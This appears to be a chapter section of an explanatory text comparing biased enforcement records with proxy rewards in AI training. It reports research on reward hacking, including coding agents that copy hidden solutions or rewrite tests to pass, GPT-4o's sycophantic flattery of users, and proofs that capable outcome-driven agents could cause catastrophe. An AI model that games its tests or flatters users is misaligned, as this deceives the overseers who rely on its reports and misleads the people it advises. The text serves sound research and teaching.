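The systems described so far produce a score or a match, and an official decides what to do with it, whereas a chatbot or a coding agent chooses its own outputs. Developers usually train such a system partly by *reinforcement learning*. They let it attempt a task, give each attempt a number called the reward, and adjust the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers can rarely measure what they want, such as honest and useful advice, so they use a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for it. The true reward corresponds to Y, and the proxy reward to Y′.

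### From records to rewards

A common method starts with pairs of answers to the same question. People mark the answer they prefer, and developers assume that each answer has a hidden value r that drives these choices:

Pr(a person prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/β))

The number β sets how noisy the choices are. Developers train a *reward model* to estimate r from the recorded choices, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant in which another AI system makes the comparisons and one in which a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on code.

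A second approach, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a reward from what people do, without asking them to rate anything. A developer could apply it to years of police or welfare decisions.

The three training labels in Rambachan and Roth's model of police searches have rough counterparts here.

| Basis of the reward | In policing | In training an AI system | Likely effect of past bias |
|---|---|---|---|
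| Imitating decisions | Search whomever officers searched | Copy the decisions or answers of staff | Inheritance |
| Outcomes among selected cases | Contraband among people searched | Ratings from the users who chose to give one | Possible reversal |
| Treating the unexamined as fine | Unsearched people count as innocent | Work counts as correct unless a reviewer found a fault | Inheritance |

Reversal also needs a sound outcome, which a user's approval may not be.

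### Goals and biases behind the same choices

Learning a reward from behaviour requires deciding how much of the behaviour reflects people's goals and how much reflects their mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot settle this, even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation.

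They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into actions and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π:

p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward function is. A record of behaviour therefore rules out no goals. Whatever an AI system then does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function for which its shortfall in reward is at least half the largest possible.

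Choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, isn't enough to work out what a person wants from their behavior. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person has no goals, or that their only goal at each moment is to do exactly what they are doing. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version that fits the behavior equally well. Someone who wants the opposite of a reward R, and always picks the worst action for that goal, behaves exactly like someone who wants R and pursues it well. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes very little extra code, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

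Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because they must specify every human bias in detail. This part is a conjecture, and all their results about simplicity depend on measuring it in a reasonable computer language.

### One set of search records, three officers

Suppose an officer can either search a person or let them go. Records show the officer searched 73 per cent of the people stopped from group A and 27 per cent of those from group B. A find is worth 1 to the officer, each search subtracts 0.3, and letting someone go is worth 0. The officer chooses noisily, according to the preference formula above with β = 0.1.

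| Officer | True risk, A and B | Value of searching someone from A | Value of searching someone from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, facing different risks | 40% and 20% | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
| Biased, gaining an extra 0.20 from searching group A | 20% and 20% | 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
| Mistaken, believing that A's risk is 40% | 20% and 20% | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 (as the officer sees it) | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |

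All three officers produce the same search rates, so more records of the same kind would not distinguish them. But in a new city where everyone's risk is 20 per cent, an AI system that had learned the fair officer's reward would search nobody, while one that had learned the biased officer's reward would search everyone from group A.

Searching people chosen by lottery would reveal the true risks and so distinguish the fair officer from the other two. Hit rates from ordinary searches would also distinguish them in this example, but only because everyone within a group has the same risk. When risk varies within groups, hit rates can be misleading.

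Lottery searches cannot separate the biased officer from the mistaken one, because the risks are the same in both cases. This is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann studied, since their observer already knows all the facts about the environment. A supervisor could tell the officer the true risks and see whether the searches change. The mistaken officer would start searching 27 per cent of people from both groups, while the biased officer would keep searching 73 per cent of those from group A. But this test assumes that the officer believes the figures and acts on them, and a mistaken officer who didn't trust them would look biased.

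Other researchers have reduced the ambiguity by making assumptions of this kind. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argued that observing someone in varied environments removes much of the ambiguity if the person behaves optimally. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) noted that an observer can identify the reward if the person is fully rational and the observer can design the person's tasks. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate worked out how far real behaviour can depart from each standard behavioural model before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

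Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs about goals and rationality *normative assumptions*. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions, which developers could try to write down. The formula for preferences already contains the assumption that people's errors are random and that every consistent pattern in their choices reflects real value. If raters consistently prefer flattering answers, the reward model will learn that flattery is valuable.

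### What early experiments found

Two studies from 2022 measured what happens when a system optimising a flawed reward becomes more capable or optimises more intensely. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, a Covid response, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. They also defined a true reward for each task but never showed it to the agents.

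In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller neural networks let the cars they controlled merge onto a motorway. Larger networks stopped those cars on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway kept moving fast. This raised the proxy reward but lowered the true reward, because passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

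Greater capability lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four of those cases. Pan and colleagues found no such fall for the other four as the networks grew. In the Atari game, one of these proxies rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points. In another version of the game, however, longer training eventually lowered the true reward. The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases, so a high correlation did not prevent the true reward from falling.

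Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then optimised answers against the proxies. In the simpler of their two methods, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

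Let K be the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and let d be its square root. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed

gold score = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy model. The gold score peaks at d = a/2b and then falls, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. Larger proxy models and more comparisons generally gave better gold scores. But a language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. Both peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

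In this experiment the labels were correct by definition, so the proxy models had no target-specification error. The gold score fell because the proxies made capability errors in predicting those labels. But the proxy's score is the language model's target, so a capability error in a reward model becomes a target-specification error for the system trained on it.

More comparisons reduce that error, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the gain in true reward is at most

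σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2*p*M)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the upper bound and risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable gold score closely tracked √(log M) as M rose from 600 to 300,000. √(log M) grows by only about 40 per cent when the data grow 500-fold. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. Neither Aouad and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues gave the labels a *consistent* bias, such as a preference for flattery. Extra comparisons would only reproduce such a bias more faithfully.

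### Coding agents that copy the answer

Recent evidence on deployed models comes mainly from coding benchmarks. In SWEBench Pro, an agent must change real software and passes if its code satisfies a set of tests. In some tasks, the project's version history still contained the official solution, so an agent could copy it.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to examine 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the record of the attempt showed that the agent had knowingly used an illegitimate method that affected its grade, or had meant to do so. The table gives the share of passed SWEBench Pro tasks with at least one violation.

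| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6-Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rise in the violation rate fits the idea that more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more, but the fall does not. Some of the fall is an artefact, because an agent that stops copying may fail the task, and failed tasks are not counted. But this explains little of the fall, because Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67 per cent on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

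Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because access to version histories and the internet may have differed between runs. They also found much lower rates on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the highest rate they report is 13 per cent.

An earlier study, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), also links exploits to training and opportunity. It gave 13 models from four companies multi-step tasks with built-in shortcuts, and found exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers trained further mainly by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate, 13.9 per cent. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman describes the link between reinforcement learning and exploits as an association.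 Simple changes to the test environment, such as restricting access to files, cut exploits by 88 per cent without reducing success on the tasks.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models. The reversal on SWEBench Pro supports that caution.

### User approval and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, four days after starting its release.

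OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare versions on a small share of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release check for sycophancy and chose to trust the positive results.

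The A/B tests measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether users approved. Like a held-out test set of arrest records, they could not show that the target itself was wrong. The expert testers, whose judgement did not depend on user approval, were right.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed. The company also mentioned users' stored "memories" as a possible factor in some cases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be closer to what the company wants, but it is still a proxy, since people can stay satisfied with bad advice.

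### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Another way to study how AI systems fail is to ask them the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether failures of capable systems will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like industrial accidents. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into two parts:

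error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the spread of its answers around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers are right on average.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all older systems by now. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science, general knowledge and AI safety, and software repairs checked by tests. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones had more incoherent errors, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

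Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as statistical theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal.

The split depends on an agreed correct answer. Suppose a group's recorded arrest rate is 30 per cent, but its true offence rate is 10 per cent. A model estimates the group's risk at 28 per cent in half of its runs and 32 per cent in the other half.

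| Answer treated as correct | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest rate, 30% | 0 | 0.0004 | 100% |
| Offence rate, 10% | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 1% |

The model's answers are the same in both rows. A researcher who had only the arrest rate would conclude that the model had no consistent error, so the method cannot detect a wrong target.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what developers intended. The second part closely resembles target-specification error. They believed their own tasks contained no meaningful error of that kind, so their results concern the first part and variance. They also worry that where objectives are poorly specified, the second part would dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink. Even a software test can be a flawed target,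 since an agent that passed every test by copying the official solution would have an error of zero.

Consistent error doesn't prove that a model has the wrong goal either. A model that never learned a fact may pick the same wrong option every time. In one of the study's experiments, networks of different sizes were all trained with the same objective, to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell quickly as the networks grew, so the smaller networks' larger bias reflected a lack of skill. The smaller networks also got stuck after losing the right path, which reduced their variance. Conversely, an agent that always tried to get the highest score would still add to variance if it exploited a faulty test in only half of its runs.

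### Copying a bad label and searching for flaws

A classifier trained on arrests reproduces the record, including its errors, while an agent trained on a reward searches for high-scoring actions, including any that the reward wrongly scores highly.

Suppose 1,000 actions are available. A reward model correctly scores 999 of them between 0 and 5, but gives the last one, which is very harmful, a 10. As a classifier, the reward model has an error rate of 0.1 per cent. An agent that tries 10 different actions at random and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose the harmful action 1 per cent of the time. An agent that tries 500 will choose it half the time, and one that tries all 1,000 will always choose it.

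Institutions that act on the highest scores in a ranking also select for errors to some extent. A tax office that audits the returns with the highest scores will pick a disproportionate number whose scores are too high. But it chooses among returns that people have already filed, while an AI agent can produce something new or interfere with the test. Wang and colleagues describe such behaviour, ranging from padding answers because raters like long ones to rewriting the tests. In the coding experiments in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models visibly exploited the flawed evaluator only if they had also developed a measurable ability to predict what it would accept, whereas an arrest forecast can do harm without any such ability.

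Some researchers treat the two problems as one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied among real-world examples of reward hacking. Under the definition the paper uses, hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than that policy does. The hospital study doesn't show such a loss. Patients with high predicted costs were much sicker than average, so choosing patients by cost was much better than choosing them at random. It was worse than choosing them by predicted illness, but that alone doesn't meet the definition.

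Several lessons from enforcement data still apply whether or not a system searches for flaws. Tests that reuse the training labels don't reveal a wrong target, and records of decisions leave officials' aims uncertain. Best-of-n with a large n can serve as an approximate oracle test. It comes close to optimising the proxy perfectly, so researchers with a trusted measure can see how much harm the proxy itself causes. Ratings could also create a feedback loop like the one between patrols and crime records, because users rate only the answers a system gives them. None of these experiments measured such a loop.

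The remedies transfer less well, because developers can often close a loophole and run the task again, while a police department has no similar way to recover offences that nobody recorded. Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks, and afterwards no agent they tested reached the hidden answers. One earlier repair had blocked the version history but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere, and they found the copy only by running agents on the task again.

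Another common safeguard is to keep a trained system close to a reference policy, where the proxy is known to be a reasonable guide. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the system's true reward relative to the reference policy's, and this bound weakens as the system moves further from that policy. In enforcement, the natural reference policy is past practice. Staying close to it would preserve the pattern of patrols or audits that distorted the records.

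In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) recommends that, under certain conditions, developers train a system to give accurate probabilities and apply preferences afterwards. If a false alarm carries a loss of c₁ and a missed case a loss of c₂, an official should act when the probability is at least c₁/(c₁ + c₂). An institution could then change its priorities without retraining the model. But the model would still estimate the probability of the recorded label.

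The difference between copying and searching matters most for very capable systems. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse agents that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designers want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent whose capability is limited to the right degree does valuable work.

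Their conditions are abstract, and real systems may not meet them. Hägele and colleagues doubt that language models will become consistent optimisers without considerable effort. Marklund and colleagues also distinguish outcome-based objectives from those that judge actions directly, such as imitating people. A system trained to copy officers' searches would inherit their bias but would have no incentive to go beyond what they did. A system rewarded for the number of arrests could produce arrests in ways no officer had tried.
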